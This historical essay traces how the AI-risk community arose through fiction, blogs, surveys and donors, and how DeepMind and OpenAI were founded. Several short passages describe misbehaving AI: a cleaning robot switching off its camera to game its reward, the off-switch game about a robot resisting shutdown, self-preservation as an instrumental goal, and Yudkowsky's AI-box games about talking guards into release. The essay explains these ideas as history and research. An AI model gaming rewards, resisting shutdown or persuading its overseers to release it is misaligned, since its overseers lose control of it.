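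AI hardly appears in the book, but it drew readers to the site in several ways. Yudkowsky published it under the pen name "Less Wrong", and in his notes he asked readers to donate to the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organization that ran workshops. Near the end, he left Harry surrounded by armed enemies and gave readers 60 hours to work out an escape, which was good practice for anyone who might later argue about how a captive AI would get out. If they failed, he would give them a shorter and sadder ending.

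Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had run LessWrong's early surveys, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013. He wrote about drug trials, politics and old books, and often about AI. His best-known essay on it, "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), describes a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that stops the waste costs $300. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farm that secretly removes its filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every owner therefore has a reason to remove the filter, but if they all do, they earn nothing. Alexander feared that competition would push people into similar traps with far more powerful technology.

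In the LessWrong surveys, 20 people said they had come from Slate Star Codex in 2013, 40 in 2014, and 85 in 2023, when the sample was much smaller. The blog's own survey also became much larger than those of LessWrong, its parent site. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), 8,043 people took it in 2020.

### *Superintelligence* and Wait But Why

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had an advantage over any blog because Oxford University Press published it. It came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September, and reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books. It begins with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a servant. Only one fretful sparrow suggests learning how to tame an owl before bringing one home.

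The rest is much drier. The *Daily Telegraph*'s reviewer found it hard to read but worth the effort. *The Economist* noted that much of it was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but thought the subject deserved hard thinking. In *The Guardian*, Caspar Henderson recalled that expectations of machines overtaking people had already failed in the 1960s, but advised readers not to dismiss the possibility.

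Musk brought the book into the news in August 2014, when he recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Newspapers ran stories about the remark itself. In March 2015 Bill Gates said he would highly recommend the book, and Altman also praised it that year. These endorsements reached many people who would never read a philosophy book. They also make it harder to separate the writer's influence from that of his famous readers, because the book ranked 17th on a list of science books, a respectable but modest position.

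Tim Urban then retold the argument with jokes. His blog, Wait But Why, combined very long explanations with stick-figure drawings, and in January 2015 he published a two-part account of superintelligence there, based on Bostrom and Kurzweil. It centers on a version of the paperclip story in which a small, likeable company builds a machine called Turry to write friendly notes in convincing handwriting. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and fills space with notes.

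### How people say they arrived

LessWrong's surveys asked readers how they had found the site. The figures for 2012 come from *2012 Survey Results* and those for 2023 from *2023 Survey Results* (2024).

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel | 22.1% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 28.5% |
| Already there from Overcoming Bias | 22.4% | 17.4% | 14.0% | 7.8% |
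| A link, mostly from other blogs | 23.5% | 22.8% | 30.9% | 25.8% |
| A friend | 12.4% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| People surveyed | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 558 |

People kept finding the community through the novel after Yudkowsky finished it. Among those who had joined within five years of the 2023 survey, it was still the largest single source, at 21.5%. The 2023 percentages leave out people who skipped the question, but counting them would lower the novel's overall share only to about 27%. The timing also fits, since the survey had 166 respondents in 2009, before the novel began, and 1,090 in 2011.

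These numbers are high for a piece of fan fiction, but they come from readers of a website, who were likely to have arrived by reading. Most of them were also not part of a movement in any demanding sense. In 2014 two-thirds had never been to a meetup, and most of those who answered a question about donations had given nothing to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality. On a question about types of global catastrophe, 16.2% chose unfriendly AI and 20.6% chose an engineered pandemic.

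Surveys of effective altruists come closer to measuring recruitment. In 2014, 39% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024 that had dropped below 10%, while the share who had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, had risen from under 5% to almost 16%. The early figure may be too high if the survey reached LessWrong readers more easily than others. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* compares this problem to surveying Oxford's Christians after the Catholic priest has promised to announce the survey in church and the evangelical pastor has declined, which would make Catholics look like a majority. Respondents kept mentioning the novel in later years, and in *EA Survey 2022* it was the most mentioned book after those by the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill. Wait But Why was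 among the three most cited blogs, though only 34 people named a blog.

The most detailed evidence comes from a late 2020 survey of 217 people by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. It invited people whom it or its advisers thought were especially promising, most of whom were working on the long-term future or interested in doing so. The survey asked for their "origin story" and how they had first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's and the rationalists'. The median respondent was 20 when they first learned about these ideas, and the median year was 2015.

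The survey also asked respondents how each of 34 organizations, written works and discussion groups had affected them. Open Philanthropy describes the answers as ranging from hindering a person's positive impact a lot to helping it a lot. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Bostrom's, Yudkowsky's and Singer's writings were each among the strongest influences, comparable to whole organizations. But organizations together received 60% to 70% of the credit, and written works only 20% to 30%. On a measure that let respondents credit individuals they had dealt with in person, written works received about 15%, half as much as those individuals.

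This seems to count against the view that writers formed the community, but the categories are blurry. Everyone whose first contact was 80,000 Hours had found its website, so reading was counted as contact with an organization. Rose also had to decide how to classify someone whose friend had recommended the Harry Potter novel. He credited the novel because he thought any friend could have recommended it, but no other book could have replaced it. That is a fair rule for deciding what was indispensable, but it assumes the reader would have heard of the novel anyway.

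The survey covered only people who had succeeded, they knew that a funder could see their names, and most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. It therefore can't show why the first few hundred people gathered. It does suggest that writing attracted many newcomers in the 2010s, and that organizations and personal contacts did more than writing to turn them into researchers.

### What the form did to the ideas

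Stories need a character, so the best-known arguments came to feature a single machine with a single goal. Turry has no competitors or regulators, and no other machine notices what it is doing. It is harder to tell a story about many companies pushing one another into carelessness, and Alexander had to personify that danger as an ancient god, Moloch. Readers who learned the subject from stories could easily conclude that the sudden takeoff Hanson disputed was part of the basic argument.

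The writing also produced a private vocabulary. "Foom" meant a sudden takeoff, "updating" meant changing one's mind in response to evidence, and "Moloch" meant the fish-farm problem. These words saved time among people who had read the same essays, but they also made reading the essays a sort of requirement for joining the community.

The clearest sign of the writers' influence is a set of correlations in the 2014 survey. Yudkowsky had argued at length for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. This has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, yet people who thought many worlds more probable also tended to rate MIRI's mission more highly (a correlation of 0.26), as did people who had more confidence in cryonics (0.22). The survey's compilers suggested that both correlations reflected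 a common factor of agreement with Yudkowsky's essays. The effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation, and a taste for bold ideas could produce it without Yudkowsky's influence. People who considered a global catastrophe more likely tended to rate MIRI's mission slightly lower.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton have studied how the community turns such shared convictions into accepted knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with common values and methods of producing knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds the forums and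 takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads the forums' papers on making those models safer.

Their account fits the Open Philanthropy survey well, since a campus group introduces the student to the book. But the account describes the field in the early 2020s, when it had career advisers and prize money. Neither existed when Yudkowsky was posting daily essays.

The forums changed how people tested ideas. On LessWrong an author might face a dozen objections by evening, whereas the fastest academic conferences take about three months. But the people judging a post had usually learned the subject on the same site. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the risks; it appeared in Transformer, a newsletter whose main funder is the former Open Philanthropy. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, researchers have to win the trust of existing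 members, even if they work on alignment professionally. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write papers for those places, and they were too busy. Academics who study language complain that newcomers from this community reinvent methods published years ago.

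Formal review also has faults. Transformer reports that some overworked reviewers now hand papers to ChatGPT. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) describes the special issue of *First Monday* that included the study by Ahmed and her colleagues. The issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. A comment thread is less subject to that pressure, but it can't replace a reviewer who doesn't already share the author's assumptions.

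### Outsiders to machine learning

Bostrom is a philosopher, Alexander a psychiatrist, Urban a blogger and Yudkowsky self-taught. In 2014 only 42 respondents to the LessWrong survey, or 2.8%, worked in AI. Critics conclude that the community built its theories around machines nobody was making. A good example is from November 2008, when Yudkowsky ridiculed the hopes people placed in neural networks in two Overcoming Bias posts, including "Failure by Analogy". He argued that people who copied a few surface features of the brain without understanding how it worked had no reason to expect their systems to have its abilities. Four years later a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and every leading AI system since has been built on the same approach.

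The mistake mattered because Yudkowsky had expected programmers to write a seed AI's design by hand and know what each part was for. Nobody designs the inside of a modern model this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and developers then have to study the model to find out how it works. His institute spent much of the 2010s on mathematical logic and decision theory, which have been of little direct use in that work. In 2023 he admitted that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had expected the technology to get.

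Most AI researchers also doubted neural networks in 2008, despite their technical training, and Hinton and his allies were a minority in their own field. Yudkowsky was wrong about which method would succeed, but his 2004 warning about trial and error counts in his favour. Trial and error is a fair short description of how training works, and he was right that it might succeed before anyone understood the result.

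His defenders add that the experts had left the subject to amateurs. According to Krueger, most academics considered alignment work "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was an exception, but he founded his centre at Berkeley only in 2016, sixteen years after the Singularity Institute opened.

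That year, trained researchers took up several of the writers' problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues replaced the paperclip factory with a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell and three colleagues worked on the problem of unplugging Omohundro's chess player. Their robot is considering an action worth *u* to its owner, but it doesn't know *u*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. Acting has an expected value of E[*u*], the average of the possible values, and switching off is worth 0. A sensible owner will allow the action only if *u* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

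Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting for the owner to decide is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, as long as it is unsure what its owner wants. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting. The owner also has to be fairly reliable. In this example, a robot whose owner chose wrongly more than 40% of the time would do better to ignore him.

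This is real progress on a question that Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky had raised in prose, and it required mathematical training. It is harder to show that the researchers needed the prose, because engineers had already met the cleaning robot's problem on their own. In 1998 two Danish researchers, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, reported that a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle had gone round in circles, because they rewarded it for moving towards the goal and did not penalize it for moving away. They treated this as a fault in the reward and fixed it. The writers asked the further question of what would happen if the learner were clever enough to resist the repair.

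Their audience gradually gained the training it had lacked. By 2023, 15.6% of the LessWrong survey respondents who gave a field worked or studied in AI. Some had probably changed careers because of what they read, while others were already in the fast-growing field and had become curious about the site.

The Singularity Institute, which depended on donors, paid Yudkowsky a salary, so he could spend years writing essays and a novel that he released for free.

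## The view that wealthy backers made the difference, and the case of DeepMind

Few of Yudkowsky's readers gave the institute any money, so it relied heavily on a handful of rich people. The Extropians' other enthusiasms also had arguments and gifted writers behind them, but superintelligence had money from Thiel, Tallinn and Musk. If that money was decisive, the institutes and the first labs could not have started without it. Some critics add that rich people paid because talk of superintelligence served their interests. That is harder to prove, because it requires evidence of their motives as well as their gains.

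### Who gains from the fear

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, begins by noting that the loudest warnings about AI come from the people building it. People who say that AI might end the world, and that they are careful enough to build it, are also asking for enormous sums and the authority to spend them. O'Sullivan thinks these warnings draw attention to a machine that doesn't exist and away from places like Amazon's warehouses, where handheld devices plan workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. He finds the usual forecast for AGI, five to twenty years, suspiciously convenient because it is soon enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to be held accountable yet.

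O'Sullivan also gives money a large part in his history of the idea. In his account, Bostrom's book made the subject respectable, donors close to effective altruism paid for university centres and policy work, and young researchers went where the jobs were. He thinks the idea spread because a rich movement gave it funding and access to governments, not because experts agreed it was urgent. He would rather have workers and local communities decide how employers and officials use AI, and he points to Māori and First Nations groups that already set rules for data about their own people.

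The journalist Karen Hao argues along similar lines in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She compares the large AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour and claimed to bring civilization. The companies take writers' and artists' work, pay Kenyan workers very little to label disturbing text, and justify this with the promise of AGI. In her view it makes little difference whether a founder hopes for AGI or dreads it, since either way he can say his company must get there first.

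This view fits the 2020s fairly well, when a belief in AGI helped companies raise billions before they had made a profit, but it fits the earlier period badly. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about a superintelligence's morals in 1998, neither had an AI company to promote, and the institute that Thiel later supported was a nonprofit that could never pay him a dividend. The fact that companies later gained from the belief doesn't mean they made it up.

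O'Sullivan's own example of regulation is also a problem for his argument. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, put its strictest duties on developers of the most powerful models, the same companies that had supposedly encouraged the fear to avoid regulation. He could reply that a giant company can afford paperwork that would put a small rival out of business, and that the order did much less for warehouse workers.

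### The gifts

Thiel met Yudkowsky in 2005, according to *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. That winter Thiel matched other people's gifts to the institute. He also paid for its annual Summit, according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections. By MIRI's count, the Thiel Foundation gave it about $1.6 million in all, which would pay for one or two researchers in California over ten years. Timelines finds no sign that Thiel donated to the field after 2015.

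Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, asked to meet him and became a donor. He helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. His largest gifts came much later. Timelines puts his 2021 grants at $15 million to $20 million. They were that large mostly because the cryptocurrency he held had risen sharply after he made a pledge in 2020.

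Musk's money came after the Puerto Rico conference, which the Future of Life Institute held in January 2015. It brought together people who had rarely been in the same room, including Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, DeepMind's three founders, Ilya Sutskever from Google, Musk, and professors such as Stuart Russell. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial, and within days Musk promised the institute $10 million to fund such research. Nearly 300 teams applied. That July the institute awarded 37 of them about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a centre under Bostrom, but most of the winners were academics who had never belonged to the community.

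| When | Who paid | For what | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Thiel | Matching gifts to the Singularity Institute | $100,000 |
| 2010 | Thiel and his firm | A share of DeepMind | About $2.25 million |
| 2010–11 | Tallinn and Evans | Matching gifts to the Singularity Institute | Up to $125,000 |
| 2014 | Google | All of DeepMind | About $650 million |
| 2015 | Musk | Research grants through the Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
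| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Grant to MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Grant to OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2021 | Tallinn | Grants, many of them for AI safety | $15–20 million |

The large gifts came too late to have formed the community, because LessWrong was almost six years old when Musk made his promise. The small early gifts are a more likely cause, since they paid for Yudkowsky's salary and the halls where people met. Bostrom's institute also depended on a rich man. James Martin, who had made a fortune from writing and lecturing about computers, endowed the Oxford school that housed the institute.

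But the donors also gave to causes that did not take off in the same way. In 2006 Thiel pledged $3.5 million to research on ageing, more than twice what he ever gave Yudkowsky's institute. Ageing research has since attracted billions, mostly from other people, without producing a comparable movement. In 2008 he gave $500,000 to a group that planned floating cities, but nobody has moved into one. This suggests that Thiel's money alone did not determine which cause took off, though the comparison is rough because AI improved much faster than medicine in those years.

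It is also hard to treat money as a separate cause, because both donors had encountered the writing before they funded the field. Tallinn gave because he had read Yudkowsky, and Musk made his promise five months after he recommended Bostrom's book.

### Shane Legg

DeepMind is a good test of this view because its founders needed a rich backer and found one through the community. The connection began with Legg, who around 2000 was a software engineer at Webmind, Ben Goertzel's company in New York. Hagey reports that Yudkowsky gave a talk there that year, and that it was the first time Legg took superintelligence seriously.

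Legg has also credited Kurzweil. He told TIME that, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast when human-level AI would arrive. The two accounts are compatible, since the book could have persuaded him that such machines were coming, and the talk could have persuaded him that they would matter enormously. He expected human-level AI by about 2028 and still did more than twenty years later, which does not fit O'Sullivan's complaint that forecasters keep moving the date back.

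He also helped name the field. In about 2002 Goertzel needed a title for a book of papers on machines with broad abilities, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, an American physicist, had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of a podcast interview with Legg, mentions both Goertzel's role and an earlier user.

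Legg took his forecast seriously enough to return to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist who was working on a mathematical theory of the best possible learner. In *Machine super intelligence*, Legg (2008) studied how such a learner would behave in surroundings it knew nothing about. The learner's performance is an upper limit for any general-purpose program that a computer could actually run. Legg also considered what superintelligent machines would mean for the world.

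With Hutter he proposed a formula for intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game. V is the average total reward the agent earns there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The formula adds up the agent's results over every environment a computer could produce, and gives simpler environments more weight.

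Suppose there were only two environments, with K equal to 2 and 5, so that their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that scores 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.4 in the complicated one gets a total of 0.2 + 0.0125, or about 0.21. An agent that scores 0.4 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complicated one gets about 0.13. The first agent ranks higher because it did better in the simple environment, which has more weight. Nobody can calculate the real total, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding K, but the formula does define intelligence as a definite quantity. It measures only how well an agent earns rewards, so a high score is no evidence that the agent wants anything good. Bostrom later made a similar argument in his orthogonality thesis.

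Most of this mathematics came from Hutter and Solomonoff rather than from the Extropians or Yudkowsky. The community did give Legg some encouragement. The Canadian Singularity Institute awarded him a $10,000 prize for the thesis, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, which relies on a self-published interview. He also shared the community's fear of AI, calling it his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

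### What Hassabis brought

Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, before any of the institutes existed. Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, was published in 2026, described those years at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. At about sixteen, Hassabis wrote the software for *Theme Park*, a game that sold more than five million copies. His boss offered him over a million dollars in today's money to stay and skip university, but he turned it down and studied computer science at Cambridge.

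A year after graduating, Hassabis started a games company, Elixir, and tried to put early AI into its games. When he looked for money, a London financier gave him a long, drunken lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader. Elixir eventually failed, largely because Hassabis demanded more of the technology than his engineers could deliver.

Hassabis then studied the brain for his doctorate at University College London. He and his colleagues asked people with damage to the hippocampus, a region vital for memory, to imagine scenes such as a day on a tropical beach. Most produced only disconnected fragments, which suggested that people use many of the same brain processes to remember the past and to imagine events that have not happened. He hoped such findings would help him design a machine that could learn and plan.

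Hassabis met Legg at the university's computational neuroscience unit in about 2009. Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's younger brother, became the third founder. Hassabis would probably have tried to build AGI even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky. He was drawing ideas from the brain when Yudkowsky was mocking people who hoped to imitate it. Legg contributed a theory of what they were trying to build and knew where to find people who would not laugh at it.

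### A chess player with money

In August 2010 the two men gave talks at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells Mallaby's account, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* history based on more than eighty interviews, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel.

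The accounts differ over what happened next. Metz and colleagues describe a cocktail party at Thiel's town house, where Hassabis saw a chessboard in the living room and knew he was in luck. In Mallaby's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, chess came up earlier, at the conference, when Hassabis, a former junior champion, told Thiel that the game depended on the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel, a strong player himself, invited him to the house the next day, and Hassabis described his company only then. Mallaby's version leaves out Yudkowsky. An introduction may take only ten seconds, so both accounts may be right about who spoke to whom, but at least one is wrong about when chess first came up.

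Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, put in £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Mallaby says this bought half the company. If so, the deal valued DeepMind at about £2.8 million. Less than four years later it sold for around £400 million, roughly 140 times as much. Thiel's own return was smaller because later investors diluted his share. Mallaby called the price derisory, but said Hassabis had "no plan B".

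The motive seems to have been a taste for unpopular bets. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a podcast summary, reports that Thiel's partner Luke Nosek championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end. Other partners later asked what the product was, which Hassabis thought absurd, since he was proposing the biggest invention in history. A LessWrong *Book review* of the biography reports that by late 2012 Thiel had given up on investing more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Someone using superintelligence to gather power would probably not have lost interest just as other rich people became interested.

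Tallinn and Musk also invested. Musk and Hassabis met around 2012 at a conference held by Thiel's fund and later had lunch in the canteen at SpaceX. Musk said that he planned to settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the settlers and destroyed them. Musk had not thought of this, and soon afterwards he put money into DeepMind. Metz and colleagues say he wanted to be close to the technology. Mallaby puts more weight on Musk's wish to dominate every important industry. Musk's behaviour fits both explanations, since fear of the technology and a desire to own it would each be a reason to buy shares.

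### Atari and the price of talent

DeepMind's first great success came from a program that learned to play old Atari video games. It saw only the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible move, a neural network estimated how many points the program would eventually collect, and after each move it corrected its estimate towards this target:

points just earned + γ × (estimated value of the best next move)

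The number γ is slightly below 1, so points count for a little less the longer they take to arrive. Suppose the program estimates that firing its gun will earn 40 points. It fires, earns 10 points at once and now estimates 50 from its best next move. With γ at 0.9, the target is 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, so the network raises its estimate for firing in that situation. The program also stored past moments and trained on a random selection of them, which DeepMind's researchers compared to the way the hippocampus replays experiences during rest.

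In December 2013 DeepMind's researchers reported how a program had performed on seven games. It beat all earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three, although nobody had adjusted its design for any particular game. This was close to the test that Legg's formula describes, in which one agent collects rewards in several environments. But the methods came from decades of university research on neural networks and learning by reward, which owed nothing to the community's writers or donors.

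Larry Page, Google's co-founder, saw a demonstration and wanted to buy DeepMind. His father had been an academic who worked on early AI. By then rich companies were competing for the few people who could do this work. In late 2012 Hinton and two of his students, one of them Sutskever, put themselves up for auction. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But he now decided to sell. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, he was not keen on joining Google but resented the time he spent raising money.

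The founders required that the buyer not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money for themselves but refused the conditions, so the founders sold to Google. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported the promise of a board on 26 January 2014, as news of the sale came out, so the founders did not add it to the story later.

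This is the best evidence in the story against a purely financial explanation, because the founders seem to have given up money for a safeguard. The evidence is weaker than it could be because safety was not their only reason to prefer Google. At dinner, Hassabis had tested Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, by bringing up augmented reality and 3-D printing. Zuckerberg was as excited about those as he had been about AI, and Hassabis concluded that AI was not special to him.

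Google gave DeepMind far more money than Thiel had. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google went on to put nearly a billion dollars a year into DeepMind's research, which equals Thiel's investment about every twenty hours. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) cites Mallaby's book for the view that Hassabis understood this advantage when he sold, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still have no parent company to fund them. Google could also reorganize the lab. In August 2026, Fortune's *The End of an Era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, answered directly to Google's chief executive, and that employees saw power moving from London to California.

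### If nobody had introduced them

Even without Yudkowsky's introduction in August 2010, Hassabis would probably have reached Thiel. He told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to use chess to get Thiel's attention, so he had decided to approach Thiel long before the introduction. He and Legg were also speaking at a conference that Thiel paid for. Yudkowsky saved them some trouble, but the company is unlikely to have depended on him.

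It is much less certain that DeepMind would have started in 2010 without Thiel. Mallaby thinks nobody else was "crazy enough" to invest, and Hassabis's lunch with the financier suggests how a search for investors in London might have gone. Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing's firm, Horizons Ventures, later invested in DeepMind despite having no particular connection with the superintelligence community. But by then Thiel had already taken the first risk, which makes the next investor's decision easier.

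Without Thiel, DeepMind would most likely have been delayed by two or three years. After the Hinton auction, a talented group with a plan for AGI would have had little trouble finding money. But by then Google and Facebook would have been offering its members large salaries, and Hassabis and Legg might well have taken jobs instead of founding a company. They would then have had no company to sell and no way to insist on an ethics board. Thiel's $2.25 million probably mattered most because it came before the large tech companies were interested, which gave the founders something to bargain with.

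More would have been different if the whole community had never existed. Legg might never have gone back to university, and Thiel might not have funded a conference about superintelligence. Hassabis would still have wanted to build AGI, but he might have pursued it as a professor with a small laboratory, or with backers who expected another computer game.

Musk had tried to buy DeepMind before Google did. Hassabis turned him down, pointing out that Musk did not have the computers the work required. Musk made a profit when Google bought his shares, but he no longer had a stake in the lab he had wanted to watch. It now belonged to the company run by Page, who thought it would be no tragedy if digital minds competed with people and won.

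## Why OpenAI was founded, and why as a nonprofit

Musk and Altman both expected somebody to build superintelligence, and after Google bought DeepMind they wanted a rival lab because they feared that Google would build it first. That fear doesn't explain why they made the lab a charity, which was an odd choice for two men who had spent their careers starting and investing in companies.

The founders' writings from 2014 and 2015 are better evidence of why they started OpenAI as a nonprofit than their many later explanations, often given during lawsuits. Even in those early writings, though, they gave different reasons to different readers.

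### How Altman came to fear AI

In February 2014, a few weeks after the DeepMind sale, Altman published a short blog post called "AI". He thought AGI would probably not work, but that if it did, it would be the biggest development ever in technology. He was curious rather than alarmed, and hoped that computers would become very good at doing things and people very good at thinking.

A year later, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. He feared that a machine might kill people out of indifference rather than malice, the way people wash bacteria off their hands. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published between his two posts, as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

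Some of the argument closely resembles Bostrom's. Altman wrote, for example, that self-preservation would be a useful step towards many other goals, which is instrumental convergence in everyday words. He also had his own reasons. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted. More recently, neural networks had surprised him by captioning photographs and beating people at video games.

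In a second post, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology and did not suggest building it himself. He wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Past a certain point, he wrote, developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection and get a person's approval each time a system improved itself. He doubted that such rules would prevent anything except accidents, because he thought people would always be the weak link. He referred readers to the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", the games in which Yudkowsky had talked his guards into releasing him. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

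### The plan of May and June 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the fifty best people in the field. The technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

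Vinge had argued in 1993 that banning such work would only ensure that somebody else did it first. Altman went further and concluded that he and Musk should do it. That conclusion assumes they would be safer owners than Google, an assumption he did not defend in the email. He may have mentioned Google partly to please Musk, who had lost DeepMind to Google. But Altman had published his fear of superintelligence before he asked Musk to join him, so he probably didn't invent it to persuade him.

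The nonprofit in this email settles who would own the first general AI. If Altman objected to one company owning it, he could hardly propose another company without explaining why that one was different.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan in five numbered points, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the version of the future that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology, and when it was unclear how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Open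 Philanthropy. He also asked Musk to visit about once a month, or at least to support the lab publicly, because that would help with recruiting. He offered to release a letter calling for regulation once the lab was under way, without Musk's signature if Musk preferred.

Altman's idea for paying the researchers is the clearest link in these emails between the legal form and safety. He proposed giving them shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Researchers who owned part of a few hundred unrelated start-ups would have much less to gain from releasing a doubtful product early than researchers who owned part of the lab. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

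### A second key and a change of structure

The founders returned to the question of control that October. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the trial exhibits, describes an exchange in which Altman proposed a "Safety Board". He and Musk would be its first two members, and it would hold the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, as with a bank vault that opens only when two people turn their keys. Musk replied that governance was critical, because he did not want to fund something that went in "what turns out to be the wrong direction".

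On 20 November Altman turned this into a legal plan. The lab would be a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with him, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule.

Musk disliked the plan. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and he thought paying people a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He wrote in an email that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) quoted the email as proof that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start.

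The quotation is accurate, but Musk changed his mind within days. He had a call with Brockman on 22 November, and in an email about that time he praised Brockman and proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (the section of the US tax code that covers charities). It would aim to eventually earn more than it spent, but the surplus would go into its reserves. OpenAI's account leaves out this email, going straight from 20 November to the launch. On the 20th, Musk had mainly objected to a lab that looked like a branch of Altman's firm, and he seems to have cared more about its independence than its legal form.

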